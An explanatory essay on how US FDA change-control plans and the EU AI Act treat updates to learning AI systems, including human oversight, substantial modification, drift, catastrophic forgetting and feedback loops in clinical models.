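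The FDA does not specify the numbers. For example, if the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points, a new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms to pass, and the maker must show with statistical confidence that its sensitivity is above 88%.

Suppose the retrained model cuts false alarms on a busy unit from 100 a day to 60. On 1,000 real episodes in the test data, it catches 895, a sensitivity of 89.5%. That looks safely above 88%, but another sample of 1,000 episodes might have given a lower figure. If the maker treats the original 90% as known, it can approximate the lower end of a 95% confidence interval with this formula:

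$$p - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the measured sensitivity and *n* is the number of real episodes. With 1,000 episodes, the lower end is 87.6%, so the update fails. With 4,000 episodes and the same measured sensitivity, the lower end would be 88.5% and the update would pass. The maker should explain in the plan how it will choose the sample size, so that it cannot keep adding cases until the update passes.

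At a true sensitivity of 88%, the monitor would miss 120 of every 1,000 episodes instead of 100. By accepting the margin, the FDA accepts up to 20 more missed episodes per 1,000 in exchange for fewer false alarms. This could be a good trade if nurses respond faster to an alarm that is more often right, but the test on stored data measures only the model, not how nurses respond. Comparing each update with the original device as well as the latest version prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed.

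In another version of the example, the maker retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this ability but needs a new application to do so, because it had planned no method for testing predictions. The restriction also makes sense for the nurse, because an alarm that means "this patient is becoming unstable" calls for a different response from one that means "this patient may become unstable later".

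### A skin tool without the professional

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices analyses images of skin lesions to help a primary care provider reach a diagnosis. The maker first validated it with one camera, but wrote a plan that covers phones and tablets whose cameras meet minimum specifications. Once the maker has shown that the tool performs equally well on two more phones, it can add them without a new application to the FDA. It cannot add a heat-sensing camera under the plan, which does not include that technology.

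The maker then wants to offer a version directly to patients. The software would analyse a lesion for signs of cancer and direct the patient to a dermatologist based on that preliminary result. The model could be the same as before, but no professional would see the output first, and a patient whom the tool wrongly reassured might never consult one. The FDA says that this version brings many risks the plan did not consider, so the maker needs a new application.

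Listing the patient version in the original plan would probably not have helped. A plan cannot take a device outside its intended use, and the FDA believes it would struggle to assess in advance most changes to the indications for use.

Because the plan excludes changes of this kind, the device stays in the same category. The maker can retrain the skin tool for years, and it will still be a tool that assists a professional. For the same reason, the antibiotic vendor could not use its retraining plan to let the tool place orders itself. A human-in-the-loop label based on the declared use is therefore likely to stay true under a PCCP.

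The protection is weaker if the professional remains but stops checking, because the intended use stays the same. The FDA asks makers to consider whether they can test an update on stored cases alone or need users to work with the new version. A maker could measure how many of the tool's mistakes doctors catch before and after retraining, but the FDA does not require this, and none of its examples sets a pass mark for it. The ventilator example comes closest, because the maker has to check patient outcomes and harm as well as the model's accuracy.

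### Automatic and local updates

For every planned change, the FDA asks the maker to state whether the process will be automatic, manual or a combination of the two. A change is manual if it involves human input, action, review or decision-making, so the FDA is in effect asking whether there is a human in the loop for updates. In a manual process, an engineer might compare the retrained antibiotic model with the old one before any hospital receives it. With online learning, the last people to consider a change may be those who wrote and authorised the plan.

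The word "automatic" can also describe how an update is installed. A hospital's computers may install a new version overnight without staff approval, even though engineers spent months testing it. The FDA suggests that makers consider whether users will be able to read the new labelling before installation or decline the update. Automatic installation can prevent the hospital from reviewing an update, but the maker can still review it before release, whereas online learning can remove both reviews.

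The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes, but it regards them as more complex and urges makers to discuss them with the agency before applying. It advises makers to set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates but doesn't specify what these should be. The antibiotic vendor might allow automatic learning to adjust doses but not the choice of drug. It could keep each dose within 10% of the original recommendation and have the software stop learning if errors rise on a fixed set of cases. The FDA could then ask for evidence that doses at both ends of the range were safe, which it could not do if the tool could learn any dose.

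Frequent updates also make a bad version more likely to pass by chance. In the patient-monitor example, a version with a true sensitivity of exactly 88% should fail, but has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If software tested a different version of that quality on fresh cases every night, the chance of at least one pass in 100 nights would be 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. Reusing the same cases can gradually fit the model to the test, and the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

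The maker must also state whether a change is global, with every device getting the same update, or local, with devices changing differently by hospital or patient. For local changes, it explains which local conditions justify the difference. It states how often it expects to update the devices, which could range from once a year or less to continuously.

Local updates may suit patients better, but they are harder to test. Suppose a hospital records only 50 real episodes of instability in a year and the monitor catches 90% of them. The uncertainty in that 90% is roughly 8 percentage points either way, four times the margin in the example. The maker would have to accept a much weaker test or pool data from similar hospitals, which partly defeats the purpose of a local model. Doctors who work at two sites could also end up using two versions of the same product, so the FDA wants the labelling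 to include site-specific changes.

### Who uses the plans

Few makers have used a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had a PCCP, and the first dated from the third quarter of 2023. Dabek and colleagues consider this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and suspect there are unidentified barriers. Timing may be part of the reason, since the final guidance appeared only in December 2024. The plans are also optional, and a maker that wants to add one to an existing device has to file a new application.

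The study also recorded which elements of each plan it could find in FDA databases. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the results were:

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

In the public records, a hospital cannot find even an outline of all four elements for more than a quarter of the plans. Companies can withhold trade secrets, so an element missing from the public record may still be in the plan.

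For 70% of the devices with a notification plan, makers used changes to the labelling or instructions, and for 33% they used notices in the software. Makers also contacted users directly (30%) or published release notes (18%), and just over half used more than one method. A doctor who has used a tool every day for two years has little reason to reread its instructions, so a notice on the screen seems much more likely to reach the person who reviews the outputs.

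*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* documents an update made under a PCCP to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. (Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly identifies.) No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before releasing the update, the maker also had to show that its performance in subgroups was non-inferior to that of the previous version.

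Fibresolve is a locked system, so this was a planned release, not online learning. The evidence suggests that authorised plans covering online learning are rare, if any exist. In December 2024 the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked. At the January 2025 webinar, FDA staff confirmed that the guidance applies to continuously learning devices but did not name one. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI after sale, still describes marketed devices as "generally locked" after authorisation. There could be exceptions, particularly since public records of many plans are incomplete.

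### Are the plans too narrow for learning systems?

The blogger Tarry Singh calls a PCCP "a scoping exercise written in advance" and argues that it does not solve the problem of adaptive AI, because a vendor can make only the changes that its engineers thought of long before they knew what users would need. The FDA's examples partly support this complaint. The patient monitor learned to predict instability, which the plan could not accommodate. In another, a maker retrains software for shoulder ultrasound and finds that it performs better for some of the children it already covers. The maker needs a new application to add this to the labelling, because the plan did not include it.

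Supporters of narrow plans can reply that a test needs a result that counts as failure. If a plan permitted any improvement found in the data, the maker could look for a measure that had gone up and present it as the purpose of the update. A specific plan forces the maker to choose the measure and the pass mark first. The FDA also accepts that more comprehensive testing could support a broader set of changes. But a PCCP is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses, or unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The restriction on model replacement matters for tools built on another company's foundation model, because the device maker may be unable to describe that model's replacement years ahead.

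The reply is convincing for new uses, because a new use can expose patients to risks that nobody has tested. It is less complete for online learning within the same use, since software could test every new version against fixed pass marks. But reliable answers to test against are hard to find. If the antibiotic vendor used doctors' approvals as its reference standard, the test would count a wrong drug as correct whenever a doctor had accepted it on the tool's advice.

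The FDA asks makers to consider this kind of overlap between errors in the reference standard and errors in the model. Independent specialists could reduce it by judging cases without seeing the tool's advice. But they could not judge thousands of cases every night, and a panel that met four times a year could supply fresh answers for only about four updates a year.

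## When does a learning system become a new system under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 also lets makers plan changes in advance. The Act covers most sectors and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the provider (the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. If anyone later makes a "substantial modification", the law treats the result as a new system and requires a new assessment.

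### Adaptation in the definition, purpose in the category

The Act defines an AI system partly as a machine that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its preamble describes this adaptiveness as an ability to learn that lets a system change during use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that legislators kept the phrase when they amended the Act in July 2026. They clearly expected some systems to keep learning, although a system that doesn't learn after deployment also counts as AI.

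Whether a system is high-risk does not depend on whether it learns. It can be high-risk under product law if it is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess that product. It can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Annex III classifies a system by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, including the "specific context and conditions of use".

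The provider makes this classification before sale. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk before anyone uses it. The draft also limits a provider's ability to avoid that classification through careful wording. If a company's terms of service rule out recruitment but its advertisements show the product ranking job applicants, the Commission would still treat recruitment as part of the product's purpose.

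A component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, and the European Commission includes drift among the possible failures. The possibility of drift can therefore help make a system high-risk when it is first classified, but drift that occurs later does not change its category.

### Where human review enters

In the European Commission's reading, human involvement has "no effect" on whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III. A tool that ranks job applicants is covered whether a recruiter approves every ranking or never looks at one. Under US medical device law, by contrast, software can fall outside the law partly because a professional is meant to review its advice.

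Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures proportionate to its risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong), and override or stop the system.

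Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. A person who watches the system and can step in may be enough, if that suits the risk. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The right amount of oversight depends on the system's autonomy, so a provider that increases that autonomy may also have to strengthen the oversight.

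Human work can affect the category itself through Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt an Annex III system in any of four situations:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
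- It prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify, because it does not evaluate the applicants. Software that labels documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task. A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for the decision. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, and adding a requirement for human approval does not by itself qualify a system for it.

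The provider decides whether a system qualifies for the exemption, although a national authority can later disagree. An update can make the system ineligible. If the school's sorting tool starts to flag promising applicants, for example, it begins to evaluate them, and its provider has to classify it again.

The exemption does not apply to systems classified as high-risk through the product route. EU medical device law requires an independent body to assess most software that recommends treatment, so the hospital's antibiotic tool would probably be high-risk even if doctors carefully checked its advice.

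### What makes a modification substantial

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. Applying it takes three steps:

1. Has the system changed since the provider first sold it or put it into service?
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the modification is not substantial.
3. If not, does the change affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system? Either is enough.

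The requirements in the third step include risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A new version that no longer met one of these could need a new assessment even if it performed better on average.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will stay compliant as it changes.

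Suppose a recruitment tool learns from which applicants recruiters invite to interview. The vendor might document that the weight given to work experience can change within a fixed range, and that the tool will revert to its previous version if the shortlisting rates for men and women differ by more than three percentage points. Learning within those limits would need no new assessment. If the tool began to give applicants lower scores for living far from the workplace, the vendor would struggle to show that it had planned that change.

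Article 43(4) mentions only systems that continue to learn, but vendors of locked systems can benefit from planning too, because the second step excludes any planned change. For example, a vendor that retrains its model every January can describe the retraining in the first assessment.

Article 15 also requires providers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The recruitment tool could easily develop this problem. Recruiters mostly invite people near the top of the list, the tool treats those invitations as evidence of quality, and the next list favours similar people even more. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs feed into future inputs.

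The planned-change exception resembles the FDA's PCCPs, but a different party may check the plan. For a medical device, an independent "notified body" usually takes part in the assessment. For recruitment tools and most other Annex III systems, the provider does the assessment itself. A recruitment vendor can therefore write its own plan, judge it adequate and later decide that an update falls within it. National authorities can inspect the documents, but the vendor does not need their permission first.

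### One recruitment tool and four variants

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the information-systems professor Daniel Schnurr for a Brussels think tank, applies these rules to a hypothetical retailer. The retailer buys a tool that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human resources department then uses the tool to evaluate employees for promotion, and feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records. The department also adds a feature that analyses applicants' video recordings.

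Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification because promotion is a separate use in Annex III, nobody had tested the model on the new data, and the video feature brings new risks. He then describes four smaller changes that are harder to classify.

In the first variant, the retailer uses the unchanged tool for every job it advertises. The purpose is still recruitment, and the Act does not specify how far a purpose can expand within one listed use before it becomes a different purpose. There is a good argument for a new assessment, because a tool tested on applicants for checkout work may rank accountants badly. But the software is the same, so a lawyer could also argue that the retailer is misusing the system rather than modifying it.

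In the second variant, HR periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. Suppose this improves the tool's overall accuracy but cuts the share of older applicants on the shortlist from 20% to 15%. The higher accuracy would not show whether the tool still met the requirements on bias. The answer would depend heavily on whether the vendor had planned the retraining and set a limit on differences between age groups.

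In the third variant, HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using controls that the vendor supplied. No code or training data changes, but the lower cut-off might increase the shortlist from 20 people to 60. A recruiter with four hours would then have four minutes for each applicant instead of 12. A person still reviews every name but may catch much less. A vendor that offers such a control should assess the whole range of settings, including how much work each one creates for the reviewer.

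In the fourth variant, the vendor replaces the tool's underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. According to CERRE, whether this creates a new system again depends on what the first assessment anticipated. As with a PCCP, the vendor can hardly describe a future model, but it could commit to tests that any replacement must pass.

Who makes the change also matters. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The new provider must then carry out a conformity assessment, and the original vendor must generally supply the information and technical access it needs. The same rules apply to a company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose, for example by building an applicant-ranking tool on a general chatbot.

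Schnurr points out that the Act does not seem to require the retailer to tell the vendor about its changes. The vendor could then send out an update tested only on its own version, without knowing that the retailer's version now scores videos and attendance.

Companies often run A/B tests, in which some users receive results from a new version of a system and the rest from the old one. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. It allows high-risk systems to be tested on the public under a registered plan and with the informed consent of those affected. If an A/B test in a working recruitment tool didn't meet the Act's conditions, an authority might regard it as deployment of the modified system, because the applicants would be competing for real jobs.

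### Does removing human review count?

No provision of the Act directly addresses this. The answer depends on who removes the review, how they do it, and what the first assessment covered.

The clearest case is a vendor update. Suppose the recruitment tool used to show a recruiter a ranking, and the new version sends rejections itself. The system is now more autonomous, so oversight designed for the old version may no longer satisfy Article 14. If the vendor's instructions said a recruiter would review every ranking, the update also changes the conditions of use, which are part of the intended purpose. Unless the first assessment covered automatic rejections, the update is very likely to be a substantial modification.

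Under that condition, a vendor could assess the tool in two modes from the beginning, one with a recruiter's approval and one without. A customer who switched to the second mode a year later would be making a planned change, so the human would leave the loop without a new assessment. But the vendor would already have had to show that each mode had adequate oversight. In the United States, by contrast, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) cannot take a device outside its intended use.

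The law is less clear if the retailer removes the review without changing the software. Its managers might tell recruiters to approve every ranking unread, or cut the team from ten people to one. Article 3(23) refers to a change to an AI system, which the Act defines as "machine-based", and neither decision easily counts as a change to such a system. CERRE recommends that the Commission list changes to human oversight among the organisational changes that may affect compliance, which would help to cover these cases. Until the Commission or a court adopts that view, the better reading is probably that the retailer has not modified the system.

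The retailer may still be breaking the law, because Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator could penalise the retailer for ignoring those duties. But the breach would not by itself reopen the assessment, and the tool's documents would still describe human review that no longer took place.

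Recruiters may also gradually stop reading the rankings without anyone deciding they should, which is even harder to call a modification. The Act's main protection against this is Article 72, which requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after sale, throughout its life. They must use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. In principle, then, a vendor should want to know if recruiters who once changed one ranking in ten now change one in a thousand.

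This gives a particular company the job of monitoring oversight, which most of the rules on declared roles do not. But the vendor depends largely on data from its customers, and a retailer has little reason to volunteer that its staff have stopped checking. The figures would also be as ambiguous as a doctor's acceptance rate. If the vendor finds that oversight has failed, it must correct the problem, perhaps by hiding the ranking until the recruiter has read the application. It does not have to repeat the conformity assessment just because people's habits have changed.

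Gradual use can also bring an ordinary system into a high-risk area. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. People in HR use it to summarise CVs, then some of them ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates. They still rank the candidates by hand. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the company has given the assistant a new intended purpose and so become the provider of a high-risk system. If the threshold were low, a great many employers could become providers because of what a few employees typed. If it were high, staff could move most of the assessment to a system that nobody had assessed for the task. (AI agents that enter such areas through their own actions fit Article 25 even less well.)

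### An update that degrades another system

Schnurr's second case is a hospital with four high-risk systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. The hospital has connected them so that the output of one becomes an input to another:

| System | What it does | What it receives from the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery | Nothing |
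| B | Suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation | The risk rating from A |
| C | Warns ward staff when a patient gets worse after surgery | The risk class from A, which sets how easily the alarm sounds |
| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | The probability of deterioration from C |

The vendor of A recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so CERRE expects it would not be a substantial modification. But B and C may now receive scores outside the range on which their vendors validated them, and C's warnings could get worse even though nobody has changed C.

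A better score from A can do harm. Suppose C sounds an alarm at a heart rate of 110 for high-risk patients and 125 for everyone else. The old version of A rated nearly all patients over 80 as high-risk. The new version correctly moves the healthier ones to a lower class, so C now applies the 125 threshold to them. C's vendor tested that threshold on patients the old version rated below high-risk, and hardly any of them were over 80. If elderly patients' heart rates tend to rise less during a crisis, the alarm may now come too late.

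A nurse who responds to C's alarms cannot easily catch this error, because the alarm does not sound. An anaesthetist can reject a dose that B suggests, but may not know that A's scale has changed. Both would be reviewing outputs, but the error came from an update whose effect on the combined system nobody had reviewed.

Several provisions nearly cover the problem. Article 72 requires A's vendor to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but the vendor may not know that the hospital has connected A to C. Article 25(4) requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. But the hospital made this connection, so the vendors of A and C may have no contract with each other.

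For Annex III systems, the European Commission proposes to treat linked AI systems as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This would stop a provider from splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. The draft applies this to classification but not to modifications. If authorities extended it to modifications, the hospital might be responsible for the whole chain, and a planned update to A could count as an unplanned change to the chain. That would match the actual risk better, but few hospitals could test four vendors' products together after every release.

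### Where to draw the line

CERRE suggests three tests for whether an unplanned change affects compliance:

1. Does it add functions that create new risks or increase existing ones?
2. Does it change the system's behaviour enough to affect its performance significantly?
3. Does it significantly affect other qualities, such as bias, robustness or how well people can interpret the outputs?

Schnurr also wants the Commission to list where such changes can occur, whether in the model, the software around it, the safeguards or the organisation that oversees it. The list would make it harder to overlook changes such as a revised system prompt or a new arrangement for human review. He recommends published examples of both substantial and non-substantial changes, with numerical thresholds where they make sense.

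These proposals build on existing EU product law. The Commission's *Blue Guide* treats a product as new if its performance or purpose changes in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and if the hazard has changed or the risk has grown. It allows the maker to reuse tests for the parts the change did not affect. The Commission's draft guidance on the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products applies similar criteria to software updates, such as whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible.

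The tests would settle the promotion case easily and help with the model replacement. Their weak point is the word "significantly". For the retrained tool, someone still has to decide whether a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of older applicants is significant, and the vendor will usually decide first. The tests also apply only when the system changes, so they would not detect recruiters who slowly stop paying attention.

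The first assessment is the baseline for all these comparisons, and CERRE stresses that providers choose how much it covers. A vendor could assess its hiring tool only for entry-level shop jobs and one fixed model. That would require less testing now, but the vendor would have to reassess the tool when it retrained the model or a customer wanted to hire managers. The vendor could instead assess the tool for all retail jobs, with yearly retraining and several oversight arrangements, which would mean more to prove at the start and less to do later. A retailer that goes beyond a narrow assessment may become the provider and have to assess the tool itself.

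A wide assessment lets a vendor avoid later reviews, which is justified only if the vendor has done the testing to support it. If the vendor tests its tool thoroughly on ten types of job, customers get a system that can change safely. But a vendor could avoid the same reviews by merely listing those ten types in its documents. Because recruitment vendors assess themselves, no outsider has to check the testing before the tool goes on sale.

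Small updates can together make a large change even if each one passes. Suppose a vendor allows each new version to shortlist older applicants at a rate up to 2 percentage points below the previous version's. After five updates, the rate could fall from 20% to 10%. The FDA's comparison with the original device guards against this. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification.

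He presents this check as a backstop and warns about its cost. In general, he thinks routine updates should stay outside the regime, since companies might otherwise put off improvements to avoid a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit if fewer updates required a new assessment. The concern is still reasonable, because a vendor that knows its tool is unfair to older applicants should not have a reason to delay fixing it. The periodic check therefore deserves more weight than the paper gives it, since it would let authorities leave individual updates alone while still reviewing their combined effect.

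### When the rules will apply

Providers do not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management.

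Under Article 111, the high-risk rules will apply to most systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble equates such a change with a substantial modification. An employer with an old recruitment tool could therefore avoid the high-risk rules for years by not changing its design, while a competitor that improved the same tool would have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they do not change.

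Companies also lack official guidance on what counts as a substantial modification. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) reported that the Commission would develop guidelines on many practical questions during the year. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and they do not seem to have appeared by early December. The Commission was also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 when it published its draft on classification in May. That draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

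*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, explains that the Act did not specify when fine-tuning a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, creates a new model. The Commission tried to fill this gap in July 2025 with guidelines under which a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

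Few companies will come near that figure. Training compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text processed. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and a vendor fine-tunes it on 2,000 patient records of 5,000 tokens each, going through the records three times. The vendor processes 30 million tokens, about 1/300,000 of the original amount.

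The threshold determines who has the duties of a model provider, but the vendor of a high-risk system built on the model still has to apply Article 3(23) to determine whether that system has changed substantially. Those 2,000 records, for example, could alter the antibiotic tool's advice to every cancer patient.

For medical devices, the AI Act applies alongside older rules. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a maker of a higher-risk device generally needs its notified body's approval for a change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group has published a flowchart for software changes, but only to decide whether devices certified under earlier laws can keep their transitional status. It counts a change as significant if it alters the algorithm or replaces a required user input with a closed loop. The closed-loop criterion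 covers the removal of a person more explicitly than the AI Act does.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed changing EU device law to let a maker agree on a plan for future changes, similar to a PCCP, with its notified body. The proposal would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk requirements, including those on human oversight and substantial modification, do not apply directly. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

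Osborne Clarke's text of the July 2026 amendments includes a new provision that lets the Commission limit specific duties for AI in regulated products, including those in Articles 14, 15 and 25, if product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify the details by 2 August 2027. Until it does, the antibiotic vendor will not know which law governs the doctor's role when its tool changes.

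## How do repeated updates change what a system does?

A maker can avoid most questions about updates under US and EU law by not changing its system, but drift can still make a locked model perform worse.

### Why locked models need updates

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model to predict which emergency patients a hospital in Western Australia would admit, using only what the triage nurse records on arrival. The training data covered 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017. They then ran the unchanged model on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023 and compared it with versions they retrained every three or six months.

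The locked model held up well by the usual measure, AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC averaged 0.875 over the six years, slightly higher than in training. But a hospital also needs to know how many beds to keep free, and the model's error on that count grew from almost zero in training to an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining reduced the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds, and the two schedules did about equally well.

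The AUC did not reveal the problem because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. The hospital saw about 208 emergency patients a day. If the model overstated each patient's chance of admission by 3.6 percentage points, the ranking would stay the same, but the forecast would be about 7.5 beds too high. A maker whose plan set a pass mark only for the AUC would have missed the problem.

Retraining slowed the decline, but the retrained models' bed error still rose over the six years. Every model did worst in early 2022, during the state's first major wave of COVID-19. Williams and colleagues retrained the models on all the earlier data each time, so a sudden recent change carried little weight.

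How fast a model declines also depends on how developers train it. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares suicide-risk models of different ages with models trained in the current year. Eight-year-old models built with the least durable methods had lost more than 17% of their AUC, while those built with the most durable method had lost about 5%. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that models also declined with age on data from transport, finance and weather forecasting, so the problem is not limited to medicine.

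So leaving a model alone can be riskier than updating it. But an update made to fix this kind of decline can bring new risks, as Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) point out for clinical models.

### Learning one task and losing another

A neural network uses the same numbers for many tasks, so changing them to improve one task can make another worse. Researchers call a sharp loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the antibiotic vendor fine-tunes its tool on two thousand cancer cases. The tool's advice for patients on chemotherapy might improve while its advice for children gets worse, and a test on cancer patients would show only the improvement.

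*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers taught the model three unrelated tasks in a fixed order: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and answering biology questions. Each task had 500 training examples, and the researchers tested the model on all three tasks throughout. For three tasks, their measure of forgetting, called backward transfer, works out as:

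$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{(E_1 - A_1) + (E_2 - A_2)}{2}$$

Here *A* is the accuracy on a task just after training on it, *E* is the accuracy on the same task at the end, and the subscripts stand for the first and second tasks. If accuracy falls from 60% to 50% on the first task and from 70% to 66% on the second, the backward transfer is the average of −10 and −4, or −7 points.

One method left the model's weights alone and repeatedly rewrote its standing instructions. It raised performance on the finance questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. A locked model can therefore also lose earlier gains if a vendor keeps rewriting its instructions. Only one method, a form of self-distillation, finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. It trains each new version to stay close to the previous version's answers while learning the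 new task.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews other ways for developers to reduce forgetting. They can mix old examples into the new training data, restrict changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks, or give each task its own part of the network. Training a model on its own answers also tends to cause less forgetting than training it on answers from elsewhere, because its behaviour changes less. Some apparent forgetting is reversible, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task.

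These remedies mostly protect abilities that the developer knows about and can test. The antibiotic vendor could protect the tool's advice for children by including a few hundred children's cases in every round of training. It would be less likely to include cases of a rare allergy that nobody had thought to list.

### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

A medical model can also damage its own future training data by working well. Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same dangerous pattern of test results, and 60 of them would die without extra treatment. The model warns the doctors, who treat all 100 and save 30 of the 60. The hospital's records now show 30 deaths among the 100 patients with that pattern.

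A new version trained on those records would put the risk at 30%, half what it is without the extra treatment. If the software sounds an alarm only above 40%, it will give no alarm for the next patients with the same pattern, and some of them may miss the treatment that saved the earlier ones. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*: once a risk score has influenced what people do, updating it in the ordinary way makes it inaccurate.

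In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the effect with the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods and trained a model on the first period to predict deaths. To simulate doctors using the model in the next period, they changed the record from "died" to "survived" for a share of the patients whose deaths it had correctly predicted. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

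Even when the model's warnings saved only 5% of those patients, its specificity after one retraining was much lower than when the model had no effect on outcomes (0.27 compared with 0.44). Vaid and colleagues had set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths. At that threshold, the model would raise false alarms for 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56.

That figure comes from a single round, and results varied considerably between rounds. Averaged over all rounds, specificity still fell by a fifth, from 0.60 to 0.48. Most of the loss came in the first one or two retrainings, after which performance roughly levelled off.

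One model can also spoil the data for another. A new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had previously used a different model to predict kidney injury, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which summarises the published version of the study. Doctors who prevent a kidney injury sometimes prevent a death as well, so the records become misleading for predicting either. The vendor of the second model might not know that the hospital had used the first.

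Vaid and colleagues tried dropping the affected patients from the training data, and they tried adding a marker to show that doctors had acted on a prediction. Neither remedy fully restored performance. Both require the hospital to record which predictions led to treatment, but a doctor's click on "approve" may not show whether the treatment would have happened anyway.

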